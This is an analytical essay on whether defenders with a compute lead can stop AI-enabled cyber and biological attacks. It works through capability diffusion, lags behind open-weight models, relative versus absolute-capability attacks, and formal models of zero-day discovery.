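# AI-enabled attacks that a stronger defender can and cannot stop

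## How AI capabilities spread and what a compute lead is

An AI-enabled attack is a hostile act, such as breaking into a computer network or releasing a pathogen, in which an AI system supplies part of the skill or labour. Defenders use AI too, and the best-funded defenders, large companies and governments, usually have better systems than attackers do. How much that advantage protects them varies widely by type of attack. If a software company's AI finds a flaw before a thief's AI does, the company can repair it before the thief uses it. It is much less clear how better AI would help once people are inhaling a pathogen. Governments that want to rely on stronger AI for protection need to know which threats it can stop, and that depends first on how AI capabilities spread from the few developers who reach them first to everyone else.

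An AI model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large number of numerical parameters, called weights. A developer sets the weights through training, which means running the model on vast amounts of data and adjusting the weights along the way. Compute is the computing power needed to train a model and to run it afterwards. Someone with more compute can train a better model and run more copies of it. A defender with both advantages has a compute lead.

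Frontier models are the most capable models at a given time. Their developers mostly keep the weights private and offer access through an interface, where they can monitor for misuse and ban users. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights instead, so anyone with suitable hardware can download the model, alter it and run it unobserved. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests both kinds of model. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) describes the misuse risk from publishing a dangerous model's weights as irreversible. Users can remove the safeguards and share copies, which the developer cannot recall.

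### Why the same performance gets cheaper

Advancing the frontier of AI is expensive, but the cost of matching an old frontier falls quickly. Training a program to label photographs with 93 per cent accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, according to *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023).

Better chips account for some of this. The number of operations that a dollar buys roughly doubled every two years between 2006 and 2021. Algorithms improved faster. Between 2012 and 2022, the number of operations needed to reach that 93 per cent accuracy halved every nine months. Together, the two trends cut the price of a fixed result by a factor of about 3.6 a year, or about 160 over four years, close to the two-hundredfold fall in the ImageNet figures. Researchers have studied language models less closely,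 but the price of a fixed result has fallen there too. GPT-3 cost OpenAI at least $4.6 million to train in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price.

Pilz and colleagues fold both trends into one quantity, compute efficiency, which is the rate at which money spent on training turns into performance. Let $i$ be the investment in dollars, $b$ the number of operations it buys and $p$ the performance of the resulting model. Hardware converts money into operations, $b = f_h(i)$, and algorithms convert operations into performance, $p = f_a(b)$. Together:

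$$p = f_a(f_h(i)) = f(i)$$

Because chips and algorithms both improve, the same investment buys more performance each year, so $f_{t+1}(i) > f_t(i)$. Two effects follow. The cost of reaching any given level of performance falls over time, so more actors can afford it (the access effect). Every developer, including the richest, also gets more performance from the same budget (the performance effect).

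Performance here means a technical measurement, such as a language model's error in predicting the next word. A capability is something the model can do in the world, such as writing working code. Capabilities may appear fairly suddenly once performance passes some level.

### Capabilities X and Y

Pilz and colleagues then follow three actors. A large compute investor spends heavily to advance the frontier. A secondary actor, such as a company that builds AI into its products, invests significantly without trying to lead. A compute-limited actor is an individual or a small research group. A capability, X, arrives when a model passes a certain level of performance.

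At the start nobody can reach capability X. As efficiency improves, the large investor reaches it first, then the secondary actor, and eventually an individual can afford it. But the large investor's money also buys more at each step. Heim and Pilz's shorter summary of the work, *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, adds a second, more dangerous capability, Y. By the time the secondary actor has X, the large investor already has Y, so it keeps its lead even as capabilities spread.

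The adaptation buffer is the time between the first demonstration of a dangerous capability and its wide availability. Governments and companies can use this time to prepare defences against the capability while few others have it. Heim and Pilz call it the "critical period", and they expect it to be short.

The sketch makes three assumptions that are not quite true: every actor's budget stays constant, better chips and algorithms reach everybody equally, and people can use only the models they train themselves. Large investors have raised their spending much faster than anyone else and increasingly keep their algorithmic advances secret, both of which should make their lead larger than the sketch implies. But people can also use models they didn't train. A developer may publish a model's weights, or a thief may steal them, and X then immediately reaches people who could never have paid to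 develop it.

### Turning the lead into defence

A leader that has a more advanced AI capability while others are only now getting a weaker one can use it for defense. Pilz and colleagues' main example is cybersecurity, where tools that run on the most advanced models could find vulnerabilities before weaker models can exploit them. A large stock of compute can also give the leader an advantage, because it can run many more copies of a model, or faster ones, than an attacker can.

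They make an exception for fields that favour the attacker, naming only biotechnology. They suggest that even a very capable protein predictor may not easily find cures for toxic agents developed with a somewhat weaker model. A defender in such a field could have better AI, and far more of it, and still fail. The example makes the exception plausible, but it doesn't explain what sets proteins apart from software or give a criterion for identifying other such fields. Their assumption that dangerous capabilities appear first in expensive models is also weaker in biology, because some specialised biology models need little compute.

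Even a technically feasible defence needs permission to operate. A cyber defence system may have to enter sensitive networks and act without waiting for a human, and a system that protects people from AI-driven manipulation may have to read their private messages. Pilz and colleagues also doubt that large developers will build such defences unprompted, and think governments may have to contract for them.

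A lead in quality can disappear when further improvement becomes impossible or stops mattering, a point that Pilz and colleagues call a performance ceiling. Classifiers of handwritten digits passed 99 per cent accuracy in the early 2000s, and progress since then has made little difference. A model may reach the ceiling because it has learned everything it can from its training data, or because it is improving at something that no longer matters, as when a device that responds to a fixed set of voice commands gets better at recognising rare words. A leader at the ceiling gains almost nothing from the performance effect, while the access effect keeps helping everyone below, so followers close the gap. Diminishing returns can produce much the same result without a hard limit.

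The leader may keep its lead in the number of AI copies it can run. A thousand copies that are no better than the attacker's single copy can inspect a thousand programs at once, so this lead should help most when the defender's work divides into many separate pieces. When the work does not divide, a defender at the ceiling has few other advantages. Pilz and colleagues therefore think that the offense-defense balance, the relative ease of attacking and defending in a given field, may matter most near a ceiling.

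A narrow lead may be worth a great deal in fields where actors compete directly, even if it is worth almost nothing in others. In algorithmic trading, for example, a trader who is slightly faster can capture the gains. Pilz and colleagues expect leaders to keep dominating such fields even with models that are only slightly better.

### How long the lead lasts

Open-weight models are the best public gauge of the adaptation buffer, because attackers can have X as soon as someone publishes the weights of a model with X. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, reported in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. Epoch compared the models using its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one number. For each day of the period, it measured the lag as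 the time since the frontier was last not significantly better than the best open-weight model available that day.

That is a lenient definition of catching up. When Epoch AI required the open-weight model's estimated score to be strictly higher, the lag grew to six months. The average gap in score was 8 points (90 per cent confidence interval 7 to 11), about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The true gap may well be larger, because open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones and leading developers do not always release their best models.

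The AISI estimate covers only cyber tasks and is based on the institute's own tests. On 70 short tasks, from novice to expert level, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Zhipu AI did about as well as closed models four months older. AISI also had models attack simulated computer networks, including one attack with 32 steps that it thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far in these simulations as Claude Opus 4.5, a model from the American company Anthropic that was almost seven months older. AISI therefore estimates a lag of 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. The simulations provide weaker evidence than the short tasks, because AISI used only a few networks and they had no active defenders. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also judged that GLM-5.2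 was probably the strongest open-weight model on cyber tasks at its release, but significantly less capable than the best closed American models.

AISI warned that its result could not show whether open-weight models would repeat the large jump in cyber ability that two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had made in April 2026. Anthropic had restricted Mythos Preview to trusted defenders because it could build sophisticated cyber exploits on its own. In September, five months after the announcement of Mythos Preview, Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported that Zhipu's next open-weight model also had strong capabilities of this kind, and that simple techniques could usually defeat its safeguards.

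Because Anthropic competes with Zhipu, an outside measurement is useful. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, October 2026) put Zhipu's GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. It used a cyber version of Epoch AI's capabilities index, built from about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test how well a model constructs exploits. The result looks much like the pattern the theory describes. Within about half a year, an ability that its first developer had held back was available to anyone, and the leading developers had advanced further.

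General ability shows a shorter lag. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used a different composite index and found that on 3 December 2026 the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched the public frontier of 93 days earlier. When its weights came out on 4 November, the lag was 64 days. The model had not changed, but the lag grows by a day every day until the next open-weight release. A figure from launch day therefore understates the usual lag, and a comparison of release dates like AISI's has the same bias. Epoch AI avoids it by averaging over every day. These methods differ too much for the figures to be reliable evidence of a trend.

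These lags are all surprisingly small. At the rate of improvement in the ImageNet example, an actor with a tenth of the leader's budget would reach X almost two years late. Yet in Epoch AI's data, Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from January 2026, is within two points of GPT-5, which is less than six months older. Kimi K2.5 used roughly a tenth of the training compute, though the figure for GPT-5 is speculative. Language-model algorithms have probably improved faster than image classifiers did. Followers may also learn from leaders through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, although several Chinese developers deny relying on it. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggests that tighter controls on distillation and rented chips could stretch the lag to nine months, but this is a journalist's projection.

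Frontier AI capabilities reach individuals later, but not much later. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an August 2025 finding that models small enough to run on consumer graphics chips match the performance of frontier models within a year.

These figures only approximate the length of the adaptation buffer. They measure the lag from a closed model's public release, so defenders with early access have more time than that, while an attacker who steals the weights or jailbreaks a closed model does not have to wait at all. Months are also a poor measure of how far ahead the leader is in capability. A four-month lead may be small if models improved little in that time, or large if the period included a jump like that of Mythos Preview.

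Suppose that well-funded defenders always have Y and that attackers get X within a year. Some attacks succeed or fail depending on how the attacker's capability compares with the defender's, while others need only X, almost regardless of what the defender has. Pilz and colleagues put much of cybersecurity in the first group and biotechnology in the second, but they don't say where the boundary is or why. Which attacks can a defender with Y stop when the attacker has X?

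## The difference between relative-capability and absolute-capability attacks

Whether a stronger defender can stop an AI-enabled attack depends on what the attack needs to succeed. The success of a relative-capability attack depends on how the attacker's capability compares with the defender's. An absolute-capability attack only requires the attacker to reach a fixed level of capability.

Chess has contests of both types. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues point out in *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) that any budget smartphone can now beat a world champion. A chess program only had to reach a certain strength to do that, and the existence of far stronger programs doesn't improve the champion's chances. When two programs play each other, the stronger one usually wins, however good the weaker one is.

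The two labels are working terms, not established ones. The idea appears in the exception that Pilz and colleagues make for biotechnology, but they describe such fields as favouring the offense, a phrase that also covers attacks that are merely cheap. Fogelson and colleagues come closer when they observe that some dangerous capabilities may do most of their harm once a model crosses a fixed threshold, such as being able to guide a novice through key steps of work relevant to biological or chemical weapons. Other quantities, such as the number of targets an attacker can hit and the ability to adapt to active defenders, have no such threshold.

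The threshold examples also include helping a user reproduce a software vulnerability. A model may be good enough to do this, but the attack will still fail if the defender has fixed the vulnerability.

### Success as a function of three things

Economists who study conflict use contest success functions, which relate the expected outcome of a contest to each side's investment. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, write the general form as $E[S] = F(A, D)$, where $A$ and $D$ are the investments of the attacker and the defender and $S$ is the attacker's success. Investment can mean money or military capability. Success can be all-or-nothing or a matter of degree, such as how much territory is captured.

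AI-enabled attacks need a third term:

$$E[S] = F(a, d, K)$$

Here $a$ is the attacker's total capability, including knowledge, skill, materials and help from AI. The defender's current AI capability is $d$. The installed defences, $K$, are the protection already in place when the attack begins, such as patched software, air disinfection or stockpiled masks. They need their own term because a stockpiled mask, for example, works equally well whatever AI the defender currently has.

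In the pure relative case, for a given $K$, only the comparison between $a$ and $d$ matters. A simple version is:

$$F = \frac{a}{a+d}$$

An attacker as capable as the defender succeeds half the time. The attacker succeeds 10 per cent of the time against a defender with nine times its capability, and 1 per cent of the time against one with 99 times its capability. If both sides double their capability, the attacker's chance of success stays the same.

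This function depends on the ratio $a/d$, which can also be expressed as a difference on a logarithmic scale. Researchers use the same formula to predict which of two players will win a game. Chess Elo ratings, for example, measure strength on a logarithmic scale, so the ratio of two players' strengths becomes the difference between their ratings.

Some models calculate harm from the difference between attacker and defender capability. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) models the decision to publish an AI model's weights. In one version, harm rises in proportion to the attacker's capability, at a rate $\alpha$, and falls in proportion to the defender's, at a rate $\beta$. The ratio $\alpha/\beta$ is the "offense–defense exchange rate". When this ratio is 2, a unit of attacker capability creates twice the harm that a unit of defender capability removes. A linear formula like this implies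 that enough extra defender capability can offset any gain by the attacker, but that is not true of an absolute-capability attack.

In the pure absolute case, success jumps when $a$ reaches a threshold, $T$, which depends on the installed defences:

$$F = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } a < T(K) \\ 0.9 & \text{if } a \ge T(K) \end{cases}$$

Suppose that $T(K)$ is 50. An attacker with a capability of 40 always fails, and one with 60 succeeds nine times in ten, whether the defender's AI capability is 60 or 6,000. But if the defender installs better defences that raise the threshold to 80, the attacker with 60 fails too.

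### The lead test

Most real attacks fall between the pure cases, because better defensive AI may reduce the damage without preventing it. The lead test sorts these attacks by whether the expected harm would become tolerable if the defender's AI improved without limit while the attacker's capability stayed fixed. For a defender with a compute lead, this is an attack's most important property.

In the relative example, $a/(a+d)$ falls towards zero as $d$ grows, so a large enough lead would stop the attack, and it passes the test. In the absolute example, the success rate stays at 90 per cent. An intermediate attack might follow $F = 0.3 + 0.6a/(a+d)$. It would succeed 60 per cent of the time when attacker and defender are equally capable, and no lead could push that below 30 per cent. Whether the attack passes then depends on the stakes, since most people would accept a 30 per cent chance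 of losing the password to an abandoned account but not of a pandemic.

The test also holds $K$ fixed. An extremely capable AI might design an excellent mask within minutes of an attack, but people would still have to manufacture and deliver the masks. A defender with enough warning can turn good designs into installed defences, which changes $T$ for later attacks.

The test is more informative when an attack fails it, because no real defender has unlimited AI. If even an unlimited lead would leave intolerable harm, a six-month lead certainly will. An attack that passes may still require a larger lead than anyone has. Measuring the lead is also difficult. Fogelson and colleagues note that offense and defense need not share a scale, since one model may be better at discovering vulnerabilities and another at writing patches. A general lead on benchmarks is therefore only a rough guide to $d$,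 which measures how well the AI does the defensive work.

### Cheap attacks, early attacks and repeated attacks

Writers on strategy call a form of conflict offense-dominant when attacking is cheap or easy compared with defending. The international security scholar Sean Lynn-Jones, in a 1995 definition quoted by Garfinkel and Dafoe, defined the offense-defense balance as the ratio of offensive to defensive investment that an attacking state needs for victory. If a state must invest $3 million to defeat one that has invested $1 million in its defense, the balance is 3:1. Glaser and Kaufmann, in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, define it as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory, divided by the cost of the defender's deployed forces.

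The definitions look nearly identical, but Garfinkel and Dafoe find a difference. Lynn-Jones's version implies a constant ratio, so that $6 million would be just enough against $2 million. Glaser and Kaufmann's lets the ratio change with the defender's spending. Both treat victory as certain or impossible, so Garfinkel and Dafoe propose a more general measure. They choose a level of expected success, $S^*$, and compare the defender's investment with the smallest investment that would give the attacker that much success:

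$$R_{S^*}(D) = \frac{D}{\min\{A : F(A,D) = S^*\}}$$

They put the defender's investment on top, unlike the older definitions, so a higher value means an easier attack.

In the two examples above, the measure separates how cheap an attack is from the property that the lead test detects. Suppose that each unit of investment buys one unit of capability and that the attacker wants at least a 10 per cent chance of success. In the relative example, the attacker needs only a ninth of the defender's investment, so $R$ is 9. This is a strong advantage for offense, but a large enough lead still defeats the attack. In the absolute example, the attacker needs 50 units whatever the defender spends on AI, so $R$ is $D/50$. Raising the defender's spending from 100 to 10,000 raises $R$ from 2 to 200. This makes the balance appear to shift sharply towards offense, although the attacker still needs the same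 50 units.

An absolute-capability attack can also look defense-dominant. If reaching the threshold costs $1 billion and the target has spent $1 million, the balance is 1,000:1 in the defender's favour by the older definitions. But once AI makes the threshold cheap enough for an attacker to reach, better AI won't help the target.

Many claims that AI favours attackers are about how much effort attack and defence take. Corsi, Kilian and Mallah (2024), in *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence*, argue that offensive uses are often easier to develop because exploiting an existing weakness takes less coordination than building a comprehensive defence. Even if this is generally true, a defender with far more resources may still be able to build one.

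First-mover advantage is the benefit of moving first. Robert Jervis, in the article that founded much of this literature, described the relative ease of offense and defense partly in terms of this advantage for states. Glaser and Kaufmann proposed treating it as a separate concept, and Garfinkel and Dafoe agree. A thief who exploits a software flaw before the software's maker knows about it benefits from moving first, but a maker with better AI might have found the flaw earlier. An absolute-capability attack may not need surprise, because the defender can see it coming and still lack the installed defences to stop it.

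Repetition can defeat a lead even when every attack is purely relative. Suppose that better AI cuts an attacker's chance of success from 10 per cent per attempt to 1 per cent. The chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts is still:

$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 0.63$$

The better AI reduces the expected number of successful attacks from ten to one, which is an excellent improvement if the attacks are ordinary frauds. But if a single success is a catastrophe, the defender will probably still suffer one, although without the better AI at least one would have been almost certain.

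To keep the risk of a successful attack over 100 attempts down to 5 per cent, the defender has to cut the chance of success per attempt to about 0.05 per cent. Under the formula $a/(a+d)$, that takes a lead of nearly 2,000 to 1, whereas a lead of 19 to 1 would be enough against a single attempt. The required lead grows roughly in proportion to the number of attempts.

Real attempts are rarely independent. If they all rely on the same weakness, they tend to succeed or fail together, which lowers the chance of at least one success for the same average success rate. A defender may also learn from each failed attack, though attackers can learn from failure too. A repeated threat passes the lead test because an unlimited lead would stop it, but any lead a defender actually has may be too small.

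### The argument for relying on a lead

The case for defence by a compute lead has three premises:

1. Dangerous capabilities diffuse, so attackers will eventually have capability X.
2. The best-funded defenders stay ahead, so by then they will have capability Y.
3. Being ahead makes attacks fail.

If all of this is true, governments can tolerate the spread of dangerous capabilities, because defenders will always have something better.

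The falling cost of training and the short lag of open-weight models are good evidence that capabilities diffuse. Restricting a rival's access to chips may not prevent this diffusion. Fogelson and colleagues argue that where a fixed level of performance is enough, chip restrictions only delay the rival, as long as its hardware and algorithms keep improving exponentially, even if more slowly than the leader's.

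It is less certain that defenders stay ahead. Fogelson and colleagues compare a frontier developer, whose spending grows exponentially, with a developer on a fixed budget who benefits only from better chips and algorithms. Both developers' effective compute grows exponentially from $C_0$, by a factor of $f$ a year for the frontier developer and a smaller factor $m$ for the other. If $P$ is a measure of performance, the gap between them after $t$ years is:

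$$P(f^t C_0) - P(m^t C_0)$$

If $P$ has an upper limit, the gap eventually shrinks to zero. If $P$ has no upper limit, the gap can last forever, unless $P$ grows extremely slowly with compute $C$ (more slowly than $\log \log C$, for reasonably well-behaved measures). Even a gap that eventually closes may widen first and can take a long time to close.

A skill can have an upper limit on one measure and none on another. A model that gets each step of a task right 99 per cent of the time is less than one percentage point behind a model that does so 99.9 per cent of the time. But if a task requires every step to succeed, and the steps are independent, the weaker model has an even chance of completing a task of about 69 steps, and the stronger model has an even chance of completing one of about 690. A defender whose work consists of long tasks can therefore keep a valuable lead after scores on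 short tasks have converged.

Defenders' lead in AI capability also has to be put to use in the target's own defences. A hospital with no AI defences gains little from a company elsewhere having the best model in the world. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) argues that a target that spends nothing on defence leaves the advantage with any attacker who spends something.

Absolute-capability attacks are a counterexample to the remaining premise, that attacks fail when the defender is ahead. Suppose both sides' capability doubles every year, the defender always has 100 times as much as the attacker, and the installed defences keep the threshold for a successful attack at 50.

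| Year | Attacker's capability | Defender's AI capability | Success of the relative attack | Success of the absolute attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1,000 | 1% | 0% |
| 2 | 20 | 2,000 | 1% | 0% |
| 3 | 40 | 4,000 | 1% | 0% |
| 4 | 80 | 8,000 | 1% | 90% |

Capabilities diffuse and the defender stays ahead, as the argument requires. The relative attack never gets easier, but the absolute attack goes from impossible to likely in the fourth year because the attacker's capability has passed 50. The defender's lead does not prevent this, even though it is by then eight times as large in units as it was at the start.

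To stop an absolute-capability attack, the defender has to keep the attacker's total capability below the threshold or raise the threshold. Pilz and colleagues suggest controls on laboratory equipment and screening of DNA orders, which could stop someone from making a dangerous pathogen even when the necessary knowledge is widely available. These controls limit the part of $a$ that does not come from AI. Pilz and colleagues also think governments may have to limit the spread of capabilities that strongly favour attackers.

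### Why no technology has a single balance

Scholars of international security have argued for decades about whether the offense-defense balance is a usable concept. Critics object that weapons do not divide into offensive and defensive types, and that some definitions include too many variables to measure. In *Does Offense-Defense Theory Have a Future?*, Lynn-Jones (2001) found many of the standard criticisms unpersuasive but still advised scholars to stop trying to define "the" balance. He suggested that different balances may exist for the world, for a region and for a pair of states.

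An essay on the blog The Course Correct extends the objection to AI and biotechnology. In its example of three invented countries, the balance between offense and defense changes with the objective, the opponent and the choice of attacker. Countryland must spend three times as much as mountainous Nationplace to seize half of Nationplace's territory, a balance of 3:1. The balance might be only 1:1 for seizing all of it, because Nationplace's small population would have to spread out to defend everything. The balance is 1:2 if Countryland attacks the more exposed Stateground, and 1:6 if Nationplace attacks Countryland.

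AI systems vary in the same way. Corsi and colleagues point out that one system can favour offense in one application and defense in another. An AI that finds software vulnerabilities quickly can help an attacker exploit them or a defender patch them. The balance depends partly on decisions about access, research funding and deployment standards, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The balance also depends on who is using the system. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) draws on an article by Rebecca Slayton for the view that the cyber balance reflects the cost of creating and managing organisational capability, which is higher for some actors than for others.

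The objection is correct. $F(a, d, K)$ applies to one attack, with one objective, against one set of installed defences, so the labels "relative" and "absolute" can't describe cybersecurity or biotechnology as a whole. Breaking into a bank that looks for flaws and repairs them promptly may be a relative-capability attack. Using a known flaw to enter an old computer that nobody maintains is closer to an absolute one, because better AI elsewhere won't repair that computer. The intruder's objective also matters. Someone who wants one bank's records has to beat that bank's defenders, but an intruder who will settle for any computer can look for one that nobody defends.

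A defence against one attack can also make another safer to launch. In the story from The Course Correct, Stateground has transmissible biological weapons but does not dare use them, because the infection could spread back across the border. Countryland then builds impenetrable walls to keep out invading armies. The walls prevent an invasion, but they make it safer for Stateground to release a pathogen in Countryland.

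The lead test avoids part of the measurement problem that troubles the critics, because it doesn't require an exact ratio of costs. An analyst only has to judge whether harm keeps falling as the defender's AI improves or stops falling while it is still intolerable, and can often tell from how the attack works. Estimating $T(K)$ is much harder, and the test doesn't help with it.

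## The conditions under which a stronger defender can close off an attack

The lead test identifies which attacks a strong enough defender can stop, but it doesn't explain why those attacks can be stopped and others can't. Garfinkel and Dafoe explain much of this while answering a slightly different question. They ask how the offense-defense balance changes when both sides increase their investments in the same proportion.

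Where an attack's success equals $a/(a+d)$, doubling both the attacker's resources $a$ and the defender's resources $d$ changes nothing. A wall along a border is different because an attacker can go round half a wall, so the second half is worth much more than the first. France's Maginot Line covered only part of its eastern border, apparently in part because of the cost, and Germany invaded through the gap. Garfinkel and Dafoe think it plausible that France would have done notably better if both countries had doubled their resources.

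They fix the ratio $R$ of the defender's investment to the attacker's and trace the attacker's success as the defender's investment $D$ grows:

$$F_R(D) = F(D/R,\, D)$$

"How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?" models ground invasions and cyberattacks. In both models, the attacker's advantage rises and then falls as both sides invest more, which the paper calls offensive-then-defensive scaling. Progress in AI can have the same effect as more investment by both sides, because better tools find more software flaws for the same money.

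### A model of zero-day discovery

A zero-day is a software flaw that an attacker knows about and the defender does not. Here, "the defender" means everyone who wants the flaw fixed, including the software's maker and users.

Suppose a system contains $N$ flaws, and we measure the attacker's effort, $A$, and the defender's effort, $D$, in expected discoveries. Garfinkel and Dafoe's model assumes that the two sides' discoveries are uncorrelated, that programmers add no new flaws, and that discoveries grow in proportion to effort until no flaws remain.

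The attacker then finds $\min(N, A)$ flaws. The defender finds $\min(N, D)$ and misses the rest, which make up a share $(N - \min(N, D))/N$ of the total. Since the two searches are unrelated, the defender can expect to have missed the same share of the flaws that the attacker found. Multiplying the two gives the expected number of zero-days:

$$E[S] = \min(N, A) \times \frac{N - \min(N, D)}{N}$$

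For a system with 10 flaws, the results are as follows.

| Attacker's effort | Zero-days if the defender makes the same effort | Zero-days if the defender makes twice the effort |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 2.4 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 0 |
| 8 | 1.6 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 |

When the attacker and defender increase their effort equally, the attacker gains at first because the two sides rarely find the same flaws. Beyond an effort of 5, the defender has found so many flaws that most of the attacker's discoveries are useless, and at 10 no zero-days remain.

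At the start, a defender who works twice as hard as the attacker reduces the expected number of zero-days only from 0.9 to 0.8. Working twice as hard removes two thirds of the zero-days when the attacker's effort is 4, and all of them when it is 5.

The lead helps so little early on because the defender's protection depends on the share of all flaws it has found, which can be small even when it is ahead of the attacker. If there are $N$ flaws and the defender makes $k$ times the attacker's effort $A$, the expected number of zero-days is $A(1 - kA/N)$ until the defender has found every flaw. This number peaks at $N/(4k)$, when $A = N/(2k)$. With $N = 10$, a twofold lead halves the peak from 2.5 to 1.25, and a tenfold lead cuts it to 0.25. A larger lead also ends the danger sooner, at an attacker effort of 5 for the twofold lead and 1 for the tenfold lead.

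Zero-day discovery passes the lead test in this model because a defender who puts in enough effort to find all $N$ flaws leaves the attacker with no zero-days. But $N$ may be very large. If a system has 1,000 flaws and the attacker finds 5, a defender with a tenfold lead finds 50, and the attacker still has 4.75 zero-days on average.

In *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea* (2005), Eric Rescorla concluded that fixing a flaw a defender has just found hardly reduces an attacker's options if the attacker is unlikely ever to find the same flaw. In the model, his conclusion holds when effort is low but stops holding as the defender's coverage grows.

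*Vulnerabilities and exploits* (Chauvin, 2026) describes the low-effort case as sparse sampling. Fuzzing, an older automated method that feeds a program many unusual inputs, did not end sparse sampling, because setting up the tests takes a lot of labour and much important software has little coverage. AI is easier to apply widely, so Chauvin expects it to make sampling dense for the first time, which would move software towards the bottom of the table.

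### The four conditions

In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model of a ground invasion, the defender doesn't know where the attacker will strike and spreads its troops evenly, while the attacker masses troops at a few points. Suppose the front has 10 points, at most one unit of troops can usefully fight at each, and the attacker needs more than twice the defender's strength at a point to break through. As both armies grow equally, the force that gets through after losses first rises, then falls to zero: 0.8 units when each army has 1 unit, 1.2 when each has 2 or 3, 0.8 when each has 4, and none when each has 5. With 5 units, the defender has half a unit at every point, so the attacker would need more than one unit at a point to break through, which is more than can usefully fight there.

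To explain why the two models behave alike, Garfinkel and Dafoe describe an attack surface, the set of all points at which an attacker might strike. Each side covers these points to some degree, up to a maximum. The coverage on both sides determines the result at each point, and the local results together determine the overall result. Four conditions are jointly sufficient for offensive-then-defensive scaling, although the pattern can also arise without them:

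- Local defense superiority: where the defender has maximum coverage of a point, an attack there achieves almost nothing.
- Defensive saturation: above some level of investment, the defender has maximum coverage of every point.
- Gap exploitation: at some lower level of investment, the attacker covers at least one point much better than the defender does, and is likely to have a real chance there.
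- Aggregative success: an attack that fails at every point fails overall, and an attack with a real chance at any one point has a real chance overall.

In the zero-day model, each flaw is a point, and a side covers it by discovering it. Once both sides have found a flaw, it is no longer a zero-day, so local defense superiority holds. The defender reaches saturation when it has found all $N$ flaws.

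To win, the defender needs local defense superiority, defensive saturation, and the half of aggregative success under which an attack that fails everywhere also fails overall. Gap exploitation and the other half of aggregative success hurt the defender and explain why the attacker does well before saturation.

Without local defense superiority, the attack can work even when the defender has done everything possible, which makes it an absolute-capability attack. For example, a hospital may know every flaw in an old scanner that its manufacturer no longer updates, but still be unable to disconnect it.

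A defender can fail to saturate an attack surface because it is too large, because it grows as fast as the defender can cover it, or because parts of it belong to people who do nothing to protect it. A lead may still reduce the harm, since each extra point the defender covers leaves one fewer for the attacker. But the uncovered points may attract more than their share of attacks, because the attacker can choose whom to strike and when, a freedom that *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists among the attacker's advantages.

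The two halves of aggregative success can fail separately. The half that the defender needs fails when an attacker makes a website unreachable by flooding it with requests. Each request is harmless alone, so a defence that judges requests one at a time may find nothing to stop, and the attack succeeds.

An attacker who succeeds at one point can still be stopped if other barriers remain. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* lists "attackers only need one success" as an advantage of offense and "attackers must penetrate all defenses" as an advantage of defense. Both are true if a network has many paths into it, each with several barriers. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Core Collapse* (2026) calls this an "OR-of-ANDs" structure, because the attacker can take any path but must pass every barrier on it.

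Suppose a network has 100 independent paths with three barriers each, and an attacker has a 10 per cent chance of passing any barrier. The attacker has a 0.1 per cent chance of getting through a given path and about a 9.5 per cent chance of getting through at least one. A fourth barrier on every path lowers the latter to about 1 per cent, enough to offset a tenfold increase in the number of paths. The calculation fails if one weakness opens several barriers, as a stolen administrator password might.

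Where there is only one barrier, finding nearly all the flaws may not be enough to stop an attack, for the same reason that repeated attempts can defeat a large lead. If the defender has found 990 of 1,000 flaws and the attacker has found 100, the attacker has about a 65 per cent chance of holding at least one zero-day, a flaw the defender has not found.

### When a better model finds everything a weaker one finds

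The assumption that the two sides' discoveries of flaws are uncorrelated is probably too pessimistic for the defender. Ozment (2007), in *Vulnerability Discovery & Software Security*, found that this assumption often fails in practice. Garfinkel and Dafoe think that highly optimised tools may find the same flaws more often than people working in their own ways do. They find that more correlation favours the defender and does not change the basic mechanism of their model.

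At the extreme, discoveries are nested: a better model finds everything that a weaker one finds, and more. The expected number of zero-days is then simply the attacker's surplus of discoveries:

$$E[S] = \max(0,\ \min(N, A) - \min(N, D))$$

If attacker and defender find flaws in the same order, any lead is enough for the defender. Suppose a system has 1,000 flaws, of which the attacker has found 100 and the defender 101. The attacker then has no zero-days, whereas with uncorrelated discoveries it would have about 90 on average. The 899 flaws that nobody has found do no harm until the attacker's model improves, and a defender who stays ahead will have found the next ones by then. Gap exploitation therefore never occurs, and the defender wins without coming close to finding every flaw.

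This is the best case for relying on a compute lead, and real searches probably fall short of it. A search by an AI model involves chance, so a weaker model may find a flaw that a stronger one missed. If discoveries followed the nested pattern half the time and were uncorrelated the other half, the attacker in the example would hold about 45 zero-days on average. A defender can increase the overlap by running the open-weight models that attackers are likely to use on its own software, many more times than the attackers can. How much overlap this achieves has to be measured.

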